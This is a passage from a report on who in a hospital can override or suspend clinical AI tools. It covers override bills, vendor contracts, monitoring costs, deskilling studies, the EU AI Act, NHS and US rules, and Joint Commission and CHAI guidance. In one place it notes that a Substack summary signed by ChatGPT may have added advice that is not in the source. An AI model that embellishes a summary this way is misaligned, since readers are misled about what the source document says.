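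Two accounts can't show how often this happens. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a National Nurses United survey in which significant numbers of nurses disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and shift handovers. The union campaigns against many of these tools and surveyed its own members, so the result can't be generalized to all nurses. The disagreement also doesn't show that the nurses were right.

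At Kaiser Permanente, the complaint is more about workload than danger. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in Oakland, told KFF Health News that the Abridge scribe misses emotional tone, HealthDay reported in May 2026. How manic patients speak can matter more than what they say, and Boyer and his colleagues end up correcting the notes. He can mostly ignore the scribe for now, but he worries that managers will count on the expected time savings and book more patients, leaving him with more visits and more corrections. Kaiser replied that it does not require its clinicians to use AI.

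HealthDay also mentions several interview studies in which doctors, unlike Boyer, reacted well to scribes overall. However, a comparison of 11 scribes for the US veterans' health service found that their notes were worse than human ones in five simulated visits, with omissions a particular concern. A hospital could reasonably keep a scribe running for its general practitioners and restrict its use in psychotherapy. Boyer can restrict it in his own sessions, but he has no evident way to do so for his department. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals in September as part of the wider dispute over AI.

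The Mayo Clinic lawsuit involves someone more senior. Traci Tamiko Eto, a former director of research operations who led Mayo's AI compliance work, sued in federal court in early July 2026, alleging that Mayo retaliated against her and dismissed her for raising concerns. No court has established her claims, and Mayo "categorically denies" them, according to MPR News' *‘If you’re not first, you’re last’* (2026).

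According to the lawsuit described in MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), Eto told her supervisors in early 2024 that Mayo had not properly reviewed how it removed identifying details from patient data. A supervisor allegedly answered that reopening the review would slow research and harm Mayo's competitive advantage. Eto later raised concerns about MAYA, a digital assistant whose team she accuses of deleting unfavourable results. The suit also cites ten separate whistleblower reports with similar concerns, including a claim that investigators tried to disguise a 67% error rate.

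Eto sent an internal report to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. According to the complaint as Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* describes it, she then lost projects and supervisory authority, and Mayo placed her on a performance plan in April. In September 2025 Mayo told her that a restructuring would eliminate her post, and her employment ended on 1 December. (MPR News dates the September notice to 2024, which does not fit the rest of the sequence.)

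Mayo responded in late July 2026 with a 33-page memorandum disputing Eto's account, especially the claim that her dismissal was discriminatory. Mayo also asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Paubox's *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*, a vendor's blog post that relays reporting from the local Post Bulletin. Press coverage up to late August mentions no ruling.

Eto did not sign clinical outputs, and much of her complaint concerns research review and privacy. Her case matters here mainly because a ward nurse who believes that a compliance director lost her job for raising concerns may stay quiet, whether or not the belief is true. A verdict for Eto would not stop a tool either, because she is asking for back pay, front pay and damages, not for a change to MAYA.

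One of her claims rests on the False Claims Act, a federal law that prohibits defrauding the government and protects employees who try to stop such fraud. In October 2026 a federal judge allowed one such claim to proceed against the University of Virginia's physicians group while dismissing most of the doctors' other claims, according to WTVR's *Claims against former UVA Health CEO dismissed, but doctors’ retaliation case continues*. The doctors had objected to billing practices and raised safety concerns. A nurse who objects only that a sepsis alert is unsafe would find it harder to use this law, because she would need to connect the alert to false claims for government money.

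### Bills that protect an override

Senator Ed Markey has tried to give clinicians more direct protection. At a Senate hearing, he spoke of nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission, MeriTalk reports. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which he introduced in October 2025, would require hospitals to let health professionals override an output in a timely manner when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Hospitals could not fire or discipline them for doing so, or give them a worse schedule or a poor performance review. Fines would run up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act*.

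The bill would have helped Beebe, whose stated fear was discipline for a mistaken override. It would also restrict the sharing of data on an individual's overrides, while still letting hospitals review the tool's performance. But it defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output", so Hart could refuse the fluids for his patient, but the alert would keep firing for others. The bill might not cover a scribe's draft note, because it applies to outputs that result in a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

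The bill would also give some protection to staff who ask for more than an override. It forbids retaliation against anyone who seeks help with an AI-related concern, so a hospital could not lawfully punish a nurse for asking it to suspend a tool, though it could still refuse. The hospital would also need an advisory committee that includes union members and has at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would help write policy, meet at least once a quarter and report findings that the hospital must review, but the bill gives it no power to suspend a tool. A sepsis model that scores patients every 15 minutes would produce more than 8,000 scores for each occupied bed in the three months between two quarterly meetings.

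California's vetoed AB 2575 took a similar approach to overrides. Users of a decision support tool would have received notice of their authority to override it, according to a California Assembly analysis (2026). A worker who faced retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Newsom objected that the commissioner would be deciding questions of clinical standards outside the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic. He has a point about expertise, because someone would have to judge whether an override was clinically sound before deciding whether a punishment was retaliation.

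On the same day he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when a tool informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. These provisions strengthen a clinician's position when she disagrees with one output, but they don't let her switch off the tool.

A union contract could protect nurses who override the tool. If a hospital disciplined a nurse for rejecting an alert, the union would file a grievance, and an arbitrator could reverse the penalty months later. The tool would presumably keep running in the meantime. To gain any power over the tool itself, the union would have to negotiate a right to suspend it or to demand a review by a deadline. A clause that only promises respect for nursing judgement would leave the hospital in the same position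 as AB 1979 does.

### Should one clinician be able to stop a tool?

If every clinician could pause a tool for the whole hospital, few tools would keep running for long. For example, a summariser might make a serious error in 2% of its summaries, a rate the hospital knows about and accepts because doctors check them. After reading 50 summaries each, about 64% of doctors would have seen at least one such error. If one error were enough for a doctor to stop the tool for everybody, someone would stop it within a morning.

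A single error can be weak evidence that a tool has changed. Suppose a fault would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%. A doctor who finds exactly one error in 50 summaries may feel alarmed, but that result is about 13 times more likely if the tool is working normally than if it has the fault. Although the error is real, she would be wrong to conclude from it that the tool had changed.

Letting one clinician stop the tool for everyone could also harm her colleagues' patients. A radiologist who suspended brain-bleed triage after one false alarm could add hours to the wait for later patients, most of whom she would never meet. Care would also vary by shift. A sceptical doctor could turn off the sepsis alert at night and an enthusiastic one could turn it back on in the morning, leaving the nurses to work out which rules applied. A clinician with power over everyone's care would also bear responsibility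 for patients she had not examined.

These are serious objections to letting one clinician decide how long a tool stays off, but they have less force against letting her start the process. She could trigger a short hold, or an urgent review while the tool keeps running, and leave the outcome to someone with access to the wider data. Staff in some hospitals can already "stop the line" for other hazards on similar terms. Pan and colleagues want clinicians to be able to invoke extra checks when an output conflicts with a patient's clinical or social situation. Those checks review a single decision, so a hospital would have to extend the idea to the whole tool.

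What the clinician reports should matter more than how strongly she feels about it. An invented detail in one summary is the kind of error to expect from a tool with a known 2% error rate. But a sound tool should almost never put another patient's drug list in a summary, so a single example is strong evidence of a fault. The right first step also depends on the tool. Doctors can type their own notes for an hour while an analyst checks the scribe, and the hospital will lose little if the alarm was false. With brain-bleed triage, an urgent review is usually the safer first step, unless the software has begun moving real bleeds down the queue.

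## Who pays for a stop, and how do contracts limit it?

Stopping a tool costs money, and the person authorized to stop it often does not control that money. A head of radiology who suspends the triage software overnight may need another radiologist to prevent delays to urgent scans. If she cannot pay for one, she may keep using software she doubts, even if the hospital's charter allows her to suspend it.

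The hospital pays for monitoring long before any stop, because without it a fault might go unnoticed. During the stop, it pays staff to do the tool's work by hand and may still owe the vendor's fees. It can also lose revenue or savings it had already budgeted for. These costs tend to fall on different budgets, so a stop that costs the IT department almost nothing can be expensive for a ward.

Michigan Medicine's charter separates decisions about a tool from decisions about its funding. If a tool needs extra funds or staff, the Clinical Intelligence Committee has to request time on a separate IT operations committee's agenda and present its recommendation there. The owner of an endorsed tool can also ask the IT department for resources or report an incident to it. Reporting an incident would probably work for a summariser that breaks overnight. It would help less if the hospital wanted to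 suspend its sepsis score for six weeks and have nurses screen patients by hand, because nurses' wages normally come from a clinical budget and the charter does not mention a way to request money from it.

### Paying to find a fault

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to talk with them about their end-of-life wishes. An oncologist alone could hardly have noticed the algorithm becoming less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths in that period.

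A monitoring budget also has to cover the repairs that follow. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes how UW Health monitored its ambient scribe with dashboards and weekly reviews. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff then had to redesign the template, retrain users and change how they introduced new users to the scribe.

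Few cost figures have been published for this work. Wang and Wang found no monitoring cost that another hospital could adopt as is. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the tool and 57% the cost of running it.

The closest available figures are for support as a whole. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-person team at one academic health system that handled installation, training and troubleshooting for an AI scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan study of AI in billing, gives salaries of over $100,000 a year and servers costing more than $200,000 for hospitals that run models on their own machines. Ten full-time people at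 that salary would cost at least $1 million a year. This is a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two institutions and most of the team's work was not a search for faults.

US government officials worried that hospitals lacked the resources for such checks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). Robert Califf, then commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an algorithm already in clinical use. Pennsylvania's routine check suggests that he was too pessimistic about detecting a decline in performance, though full validation requires more than that.

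The department accountable for a tool may not be the one that pays to monitor it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of health organisations and companies, offers a chart of responsibilities in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The chart makes a tool's business owner accountable for monitoring its performance and drift. But participants at a July 2026 meeting of health IT leaders complained that IT has to maintain the tools without any funding for it, DHInsights reports. One leader's hospital had bought radiology triage tools with a business case that left out the training for doctors and new compliance work each tool needed. Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health said that its IT workforce had grown from under 300 before its record system went live in 2013 to more than 1,000. Much of that growth presumably has nothing to do with AI, but each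 new tool adds to IT's work.

An IT manager with a fixed budget has to choose between checking an old tool and installing a new one that another department is waiting for. The business owner might not press for the check, since she could lose a tool her staff like.

### Paying while the tool is off

The cost of the fallback depends on what managers did with the time the tool saved. Three hospitals in Taiwan used a large language model to draft nurses' handover notes in late 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* estimates that the hospitals together saved 474 to 981 hours a month, with running costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month. It values the nurses' time at $10 an hour, but counts the saved time as a budget saving only if staffing or overtime falls.

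If the hospitals had kept all their nurses and then suspended the model, the nurses would have written the notes themselves and perhaps gone home later. But if managers had already cut the nurses' hours, the hospitals would have had to replace the equivalent of about three to six full-time nurses at short notice. Boyer, the Kaiser psychotherapist, feared something similar with his scribe.

Staff may also replace a suspended tool with a personal one. At the July meeting, a moderator asked how many people would be tempted to use their favourite personal AI at work if they could get away with it, and almost everybody raised a hand. The roughly 50 people in the room were mostly executives, academics and sponsors, so the poll is weak evidence about ward doctors. A hospital that suspends its summariser would still be wise to check whether doctors have started pasting records into a chatbot it doesn't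 monitor.

Whether a hospital keeps paying the vendor after it stops a tool depends on the pricing. Under usage-based pricing, the charges stop when the use stops. Natarajan and colleagues report that Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, a scribe, costs $0.25 per session on its pay-as-you-go plan. Microsoft also sells it by subscription and under a mixed plan. Subscription fees normally continue while the tool is off, and so do minimum fees in usage contracts. A hospital that hosts its own model owes no usage fee but still pays for the servers and the people who run them. A fixed licence is a poor arrangement for a tool the hospital might have to suspend, though hospitals may reasonably prefer one because it makes spending predictable.

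Even a refund from the vendor may not reach the ward that needs it. If central administration pays for the licence, the refund goes back to the central budget, while the ward still has to pay its nurses for the extra hours.

The finance office usually notices the revenue lost from a stop. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* notes that scribes may raise income in the short term, because fuller notes capture more billable items or support codes for more complex care. If a hospital expects an extra $3 per visit from its scribe and has 40,000 visits a month, a one-month suspension would leave a $120,000 gap in its budget. But errors in the notes can also alter billing levels and lead to audits. Some of the income that makes the finance office resist a suspension could therefore come from the same errors that justify it.

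Managers can also overestimate a tool's contribution. Natarajan and colleagues cite a cardiothoracic surgery department whose monthly cases rose by 7% after it introduced image-based AI. The department also changed its procedures at the same time, including how it notified surgeons, so the study could not separate the effects. A finance director who attributed the whole 7% to the software would overestimate the cost of a pause.

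Each of these people has a reason to hesitate before stopping the tool that the others may not see. The department head has to staff the shifts, and the finance director has a target to meet. Nobody's budget includes the cost of the harm a stop would prevent, at least until a patient sues.

### What the contract allows

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes sample clauses for contracts with AI vendors. The clauses are optional, and the guide warns that some vendors offer one-sided terms, so many hospitals have probably signed less favourable contracts.

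The sample termination clause lets either side end the contract with 90 days' notice, or 30 days after giving notice of a breach if the other side has not fixed it. It does not provide for temporary suspension. A hospital could switch the tool off anyway, but it would presumably keep paying. With a licence of $365,000 a year, the 90-day notice period would cost $90,000.

Ending the contract for breach is quicker but requires the vendor to have broken a promise. If a sepsis score becomes less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed, the vendor may not have broken one. In another sample clause, the vendor guarantees a stated accuracy, measured by an agreed method, so a drop below that level would be a breach whatever its cause. The vendor would still get its 30 days to repair the tool, and the hospital needs to be able to keep the tool off during that time.

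Service credits, which are partial refunds for poor service, may be less useful than they look. In the sample clause, the vendor promises 99.9% availability and refunds 5% for each 0.1 percentage point below that. A tool that gives wrong answers all month still counts as available, so the hospital gets no refund. If the hospital switches the tool off itself, the vendor can argue that the service was available throughout.

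A clause that suspended fees during a safety stop would fill this gap. Vendors could fairly object that a hospital short of cash might claim a safety concern to avoid paying. To discourage this, the contract could require a written reason for each stop and limit the number of days without fees.

The guide covers updates in more detail. The vendor has to send release notes at least 30 days before an update and install it first in a test environment, where the hospital can delay or reject it. For security patches, the guide suggests 72 hours' notice. If an update makes the tool worse, the vendor has to help the hospital return to the earlier version. This is a good remedy for a bad update, but it won't help much when the hospital's patients have changed, because the earlier version will be used on the same patients. The guide's chart also makes the chief information officer and the business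 owner jointly accountable for the return, so they would have to agree on it, possibly at night.

A hospital needs access to system logs to find the patients a fault has affected. If a summariser has mixed up drug lists, someone has to work out which summaries were wrong and who read them. The sample audit clause lets the hospital inspect the vendor's records and systems after 30 days' notice, which is far too slow for this. A separate incident clause works better because it requires the vendor to report critical failures within two hours and provide system logs for the investigation.

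Liability clauses affect how much a hospital risks by leaving a doubtful tool on. The sample clause caps the vendor's total liability, with exceptions for data breaches, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and violations of privacy law. Patient harm caused by ordinary negligence is not an exception, although the guide's commentary warns against an inappropriate cap on damages for such harm. The hospital could have to pay any damages above the cap. That risk ought to encourage early stops, but the bill may arrive years later and go to the hospital's insurer, whereas a ward that stops the tool has to find nurses that night.

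The vendor's promise to cover claims over AI outputs also depends on the hospital's "proper use" of the tool. A vendor might argue that a hospital was no longer using the tool properly if it kept using it after finding a serious fault.

The people who would have to stop a tool may have little say in these terms. In the guide's chart, lawyers and the purchasing department negotiate the contract and consult several people, including the business owner. Unless the owner asks what happens to the fees during a suspension, the question might not come up until the tool is first suspended.

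### Features inside the record system

A hospital has less control over AI that arrives inside software it already owns. According to the guide, many organisations learn about this AI only when they compile an inventory. They find that their record system has activated AI decision support, or that a software update has added AI functions to a medical device, and that nobody assessed the risk. McCaney expects nearly every product a health system buys to contain a model that updates on the vendor's schedule. Since no hospital can monitor them all, she predicts that hospitals will choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their models.

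A hospital unhappy with one summary feature cannot realistically threaten to end the contract, because it would have to replace the software that holds every patient's record. The feature may also have no separate price, which would leave the hospital with no fee to withhold.

The right to reject an update is also less useful in this setting. If one release contains a new version of the sepsis model and a repair to the medication list, a hospital that refuses the release goes without the repair. A separate switch for each AI feature, off until the hospital turns it on, would work better. Vendors can reasonably object to letting hospitals refuse updates, because supporting hundreds of hospitals on different versions is expensive and old versions may have security holes. That objection mostly doesn't apply to switches, since a hospital can keep a feature off while running the current version.

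Close integration makes a tool convenient to use but harder to stop using. Wang and Wang describe an evaluation of ambient scribes in one English region, where scribes built into the record system needed templates, standardisation and validation before they worked well. Standalone scribes were easier to start using, but clinicians had to copy the notes into the record by hand. They would presumably be easier to drop too, since the hospital would have built less around them. Natarajan and colleagues want hospitals to design their workflows so that they can replace a tool without rebuilding everything around it.

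### Reliance and loss of skill

The longer a hospital relies on a tool, the more disruptive a stop becomes. Managers adjust the rota to the tool, and new staff never learn the old routine. Experienced staff may also get worse at the work the tool has taken over, which would leave the hospital with a weaker fallback than it had before it bought the tool.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date of the examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma,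 a growth that can turn into cancer.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, gives several reasons for caution about the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. For example, 62% were women in the first and 55% in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences but could not exclude others. They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

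The study also drew letters in the journal that published it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably spots polyps. They consider this dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, which trials should now test.

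A Norwegian trial more closely resembled what happens after a suspension. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

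| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If this is right, the loss may fade at a hospital that suspends a tool for everyone, but may not at one that runs the tool on alternate days.

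The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a rate of roughly 23% to 31% after the software was removed, and a rate at the low end would mean a fall almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors did gain from it, but they were still learning, and improvement from practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

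The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rate without the software held steady after the software was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Colonoscopy is also a narrow visual task, so a nurse who has relied on a sepsis alert for three years might lose more or less skill than a doctor who has used this software.

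Hospitals can pay to maintain doctors' ability to work without the software. van de Sande and colleagues suggest regular sessions with it disabled and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. In routine care, such sessions could deprive patients of a helpful tool, as it seems to have been for patients of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors. Simulated examinations avoid that risk but take doctors away from patients for an hour or two, and a department would have to pay for those hours even in years when it never stops the tool.

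## What do law and accreditation require?

Few rules written for AI require anyone to be able to stop it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The survey covers AI in general, but the rules that affect hospitals look similar.

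European Union law will require hospitals to suspend certain risky AI tools, but the requirement is not yet in force. In the United States, most hospitals have voluntary guidance on AI governance and a few binding rules that address stopping a tool only indirectly.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This probably includes sepsis scores and programs that look for brain bleeds. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be high-risk.

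Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how the vendor designs a high-risk system. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez is broadly right that this requires high-risk systems to be capable of interruption, but the Act requires the ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves vendors some room to argue about what a particular product needs.

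A safe state is also hard to define for some clinical tools. If triage software stops after reordering the radiologists' queue, the scans may stay in the order it gave them. A vendor could call that a safe halt because the software is no longer changing anything, but a radiologist might disagree if a fault had already pushed urgent scans to the bottom.

Article 26 applies to organisations that use a high-risk system, including hospitals. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. The Act does not specify how much authority is necessary. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to interrupt the system, so a hospital would struggle to defend an arrangement in which its sole overseer could only dismiss individual alerts. The hospital can otherwise organise oversight as it likes, and could appoint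 the head of radiology, the chief medical officer or a doctor on call.

Paragraph 5 contains the clearest duty to stop. If a hospital has reason to think a tool may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. The hospital does not have to wait for a patient to be harmed or for the vendor to agree.

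The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which defines it as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A summariser that mixed up patients' drug lists would very likely meet that definition, but one that made only its usual, accepted number of errors probably would not.

This duty gives the hospital as an organisation something close to pause authority, but it does not settle who in the hospital exercises it. A doctor who finds the mixed-up drug lists at two in the morning cannot suspend the summariser on her own authority under Article 26. The hospital would have to suspend the tool once it had reason to suspect the risk, but it might not know of the risk until her report reached somebody able to act. Perez criticises laws on stopping AI for rarely settling who may stop a system and when. In the EU, that criticism fits Article 14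 better than Article 26, which at least places the duty on the hospital.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the later date for regulated products, which include medical devices. Hospitals should check the amended text before relying on that date for a particular device, because an amendment can also change which duties apply.

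### England's clinical safety officers

In England, the binding information standard DCB0160 covers NHS organisations that deploy health IT systems, whether or not the systems use AI. Its 2018 version requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees the work of identifying hazards, logging them and making the case that the system is safe enough to use. Senior management authorises the deployment and accepts the remaining risk.

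A safety officer who has already studied a tool's hazards is a good person to decide whether a new fault is serious. But the standard leaves the decision to deploy with management, and it does not expressly let the officer suspend a tool without asking. An NHS hospital could give the officer that power in its own policy.

In 2025 NHS England also warned NHS organisations about AI scribes that were already in wide use but did not meet its requirements. A warning like this gives a hospital a reason to withdraw a scribe even if nobody has found a mistake in its notes. It is less useful when an approved scribe starts making mistakes later.

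### Federal rules in the United States

*AI Governance in Health Care*, an overview by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), concludes that this leaves clinicians, IT teams and health system leaders to determine what is safe. Several narrower federal rules affect parts of that decision.

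The federal rule 45 CFR 92.210 applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to tools that support clinical decisions. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, so it binds nearly every US hospital. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use factors such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The law firm Baker Donelson confirms that Section 1557 remains in force despite the Trump administration's deregulation of AI.

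Suppose an audit finds that a sepsis score misses far more cases among Black patients. The hospital must respond, perhaps by narrowing the tool's use, adjusting the threshold or suspending the tool. The rule does not require a particular response or a named person with the power to choose one. It would not help with a fault that affected every group equally.

Hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs face a more direct requirement. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes many clinical uses. These safeguards include testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human oversight. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

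So the department may have to stop a tool because somebody skipped the safeguards, even if the tool works well. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies and does not give a doctor in a veterans' hospital the right to switch anything off. It also works only if the agency notices problems. In January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that its health service had no formal mechanism for managing the risks of the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using.

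A different federal rule applies to the software itself. Companies that want federal certification for their record systems must meet criteria that include one on decision support. According to *Decision support interventions* (2024), the government's guide to this criterion, the software must allow decision support to be "configured by a limited set of identified users based on a user's role". Each hospital decides who those users are.

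The criterion partly explains why a ward doctor cannot access the settings of a sepsis alert, but it does not determine whether the users who can access them need a committee's agreement first. Baker Donelson notes that a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, may limit the requirements on AI in certified software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices. It had authorised more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices by March 2026, according to Baker Donelson. For some of them, the vendor can agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes and then make those changes without a new application. An authorised tool may therefore behave differently from the version a hospital tested. Baker Donelson advises hospitals to validate tools locally whatever their FDA status.

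### State laws

State laws focus more on disclosing the use of AI than on stopping it. Baker Donelson reports that Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis and to review every record that AI creates. Utah requires prominent disclosure when generative AI contributes to medical decisions. From January 2027, Arizona will require documented consent before a patient receives a service that involves AI.

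Consent rules let a patient keep a tool out of her own care. If she refuses to be recorded, the doctor leaves the AI scribe off and types the note. The scribe still drafts notes for other patients, so she has no more power than the doctor to stop its use across the hospital.

The Texas duty to review records makes more work for a doctor whose AI scribe is faulty, but it doesn't give her a way to get the scribe suspended. California's AB 1979 doesn't either.

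In May 2026 Colorado replaced one of the broadest state laws on high-risk AI with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its obligations, according to Baker Donelson. The exemption will apply to most hospitals, because HIPAA covers them.

Perez similarly concludes that state AI laws in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. A hospital could comply with all of these duties and still have nobody authorised to suspend its sepsis score.

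### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission inspects and accredits hospitals across the United States, and many hospitals depend on its accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for Medicare payments. In September 2025, it published its first guidance on AI, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups.

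Under the guidance, each hospital should set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, which can be part of an existing committee. At least one person with suitable technical expertise should lead the use of AI across the organisation. The board should receive regular updates on how the hospital uses AI, the results and anything that may have gone wrong.

Hospitals should also identify who is responsible for monitoring their tools. The Joint Commission and CHAI want tools that influence clinical decisions to be checked more often than tools for paperwork. They also want a process for reporting harm or persistent errors to hospital leaders and vendors. The sections on governance and monitoring do not specify who may suspend a tool after such a report. A hospital could follow those sections and still have, like Michigan Medicine, a committee with no stated power to stop a tool.

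Following the advice to use existing safety structures could save time. If a hospital already has a patient safety manager on call at night, adding AI to that person's duties is quicker than creating a new post. The manager would still need to know whether she may order an analyst to disable the tool.

The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events anonymously to an independent organisation, such as when a tool performs much worse after an update. One hospital's report could prompt others to check the same tool, if the report identifies the product and version and reaches them soon enough. However, reporting is voluntary, and a hospital that has already suspended a tool has little to gain from reporting the problem.

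*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding, so a hospital does not violate an accreditation standard just by ignoring it.

### What the CHAI playbooks add

On 27 May 2026, CHAI followed the guidance with more detailed advice in eight governance playbooks, which it developed with more than 150 people working on health AI (CHAI, 2026). The playbooks set out basic controls that each organisation should adapt to its circumstances.

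CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides summarising the playbooks for community health centres, lists "escalation paths and decision rights" among the topics of the playbook on organisational structures. Decision rights could include the right to suspend a tool, or they could mean the right to approve a purchase. The slides do not specify which decisions are meant or who should make them.

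The slides are clearer about retiring tools. They advise health centres to set criteria for decommissioning a tool, monitor its performance, create a process for reporting incidents, include audit and exit terms in contracts, and fund governance from the regular budget. A centre that followed this advice would know when to retire a poor tool and might have some money to monitor it, but it would still have to decide who may turn the tool off outside working hours.

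According to *From AI Principles to Governed Practice*, a post on p4sc4l's Substack, the playbooks go further. The post lists "authority to suspend tools" among the things an organisation needs when staff escalate a concern. It also mentions named recipients and deadlines, which would fill the gap in Nebraska's policy. But the post is signed "by ChatGPT-5.5", and a language model can easily add its own advice when it summarises a document. CHAI's press release and slides do not confirm the claim, so hospitals should rely on the wording of the playbooks, which are free to download.

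CHAI's risk tool could help a hospital decide which AI tools need someone available to stop them at any hour. Its criteria include how serious a failure would be, how much time there is to intervene after a wrong output, and whether an expert reviews the output before anyone acts on it. An AI agent that phones patients would score badly on expert review, while an AI scribe whose notes a doctor reads before signing would score better. CHAI presents the tool as a way to rate risk, so the hospital would be extending its use by applying it to pause authority.

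Some of the people who use these tools helped develop the playbooks, including Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), he recalls making sure the text explicitly named nurses as members of AI governance. He thinks users should take part throughout a tool's life, including in decisions about whether to keep it. His proposal would give nurses a say in retiring a tool, but a focus group or advisory council of the kind he mentions could not suspend one overnight.

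### Voluntary certification

The Joint Commission launched a certification for the responsible use of AI on 1 June 2026, according to The Manila Times' *Joint Commission Releases First of Its Kind Exclusively Designed for Healthcare Organizations* (2026), a reprinted press release. US hospitals and health systems can apply if they wish. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes five areas that the standards cover:

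- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
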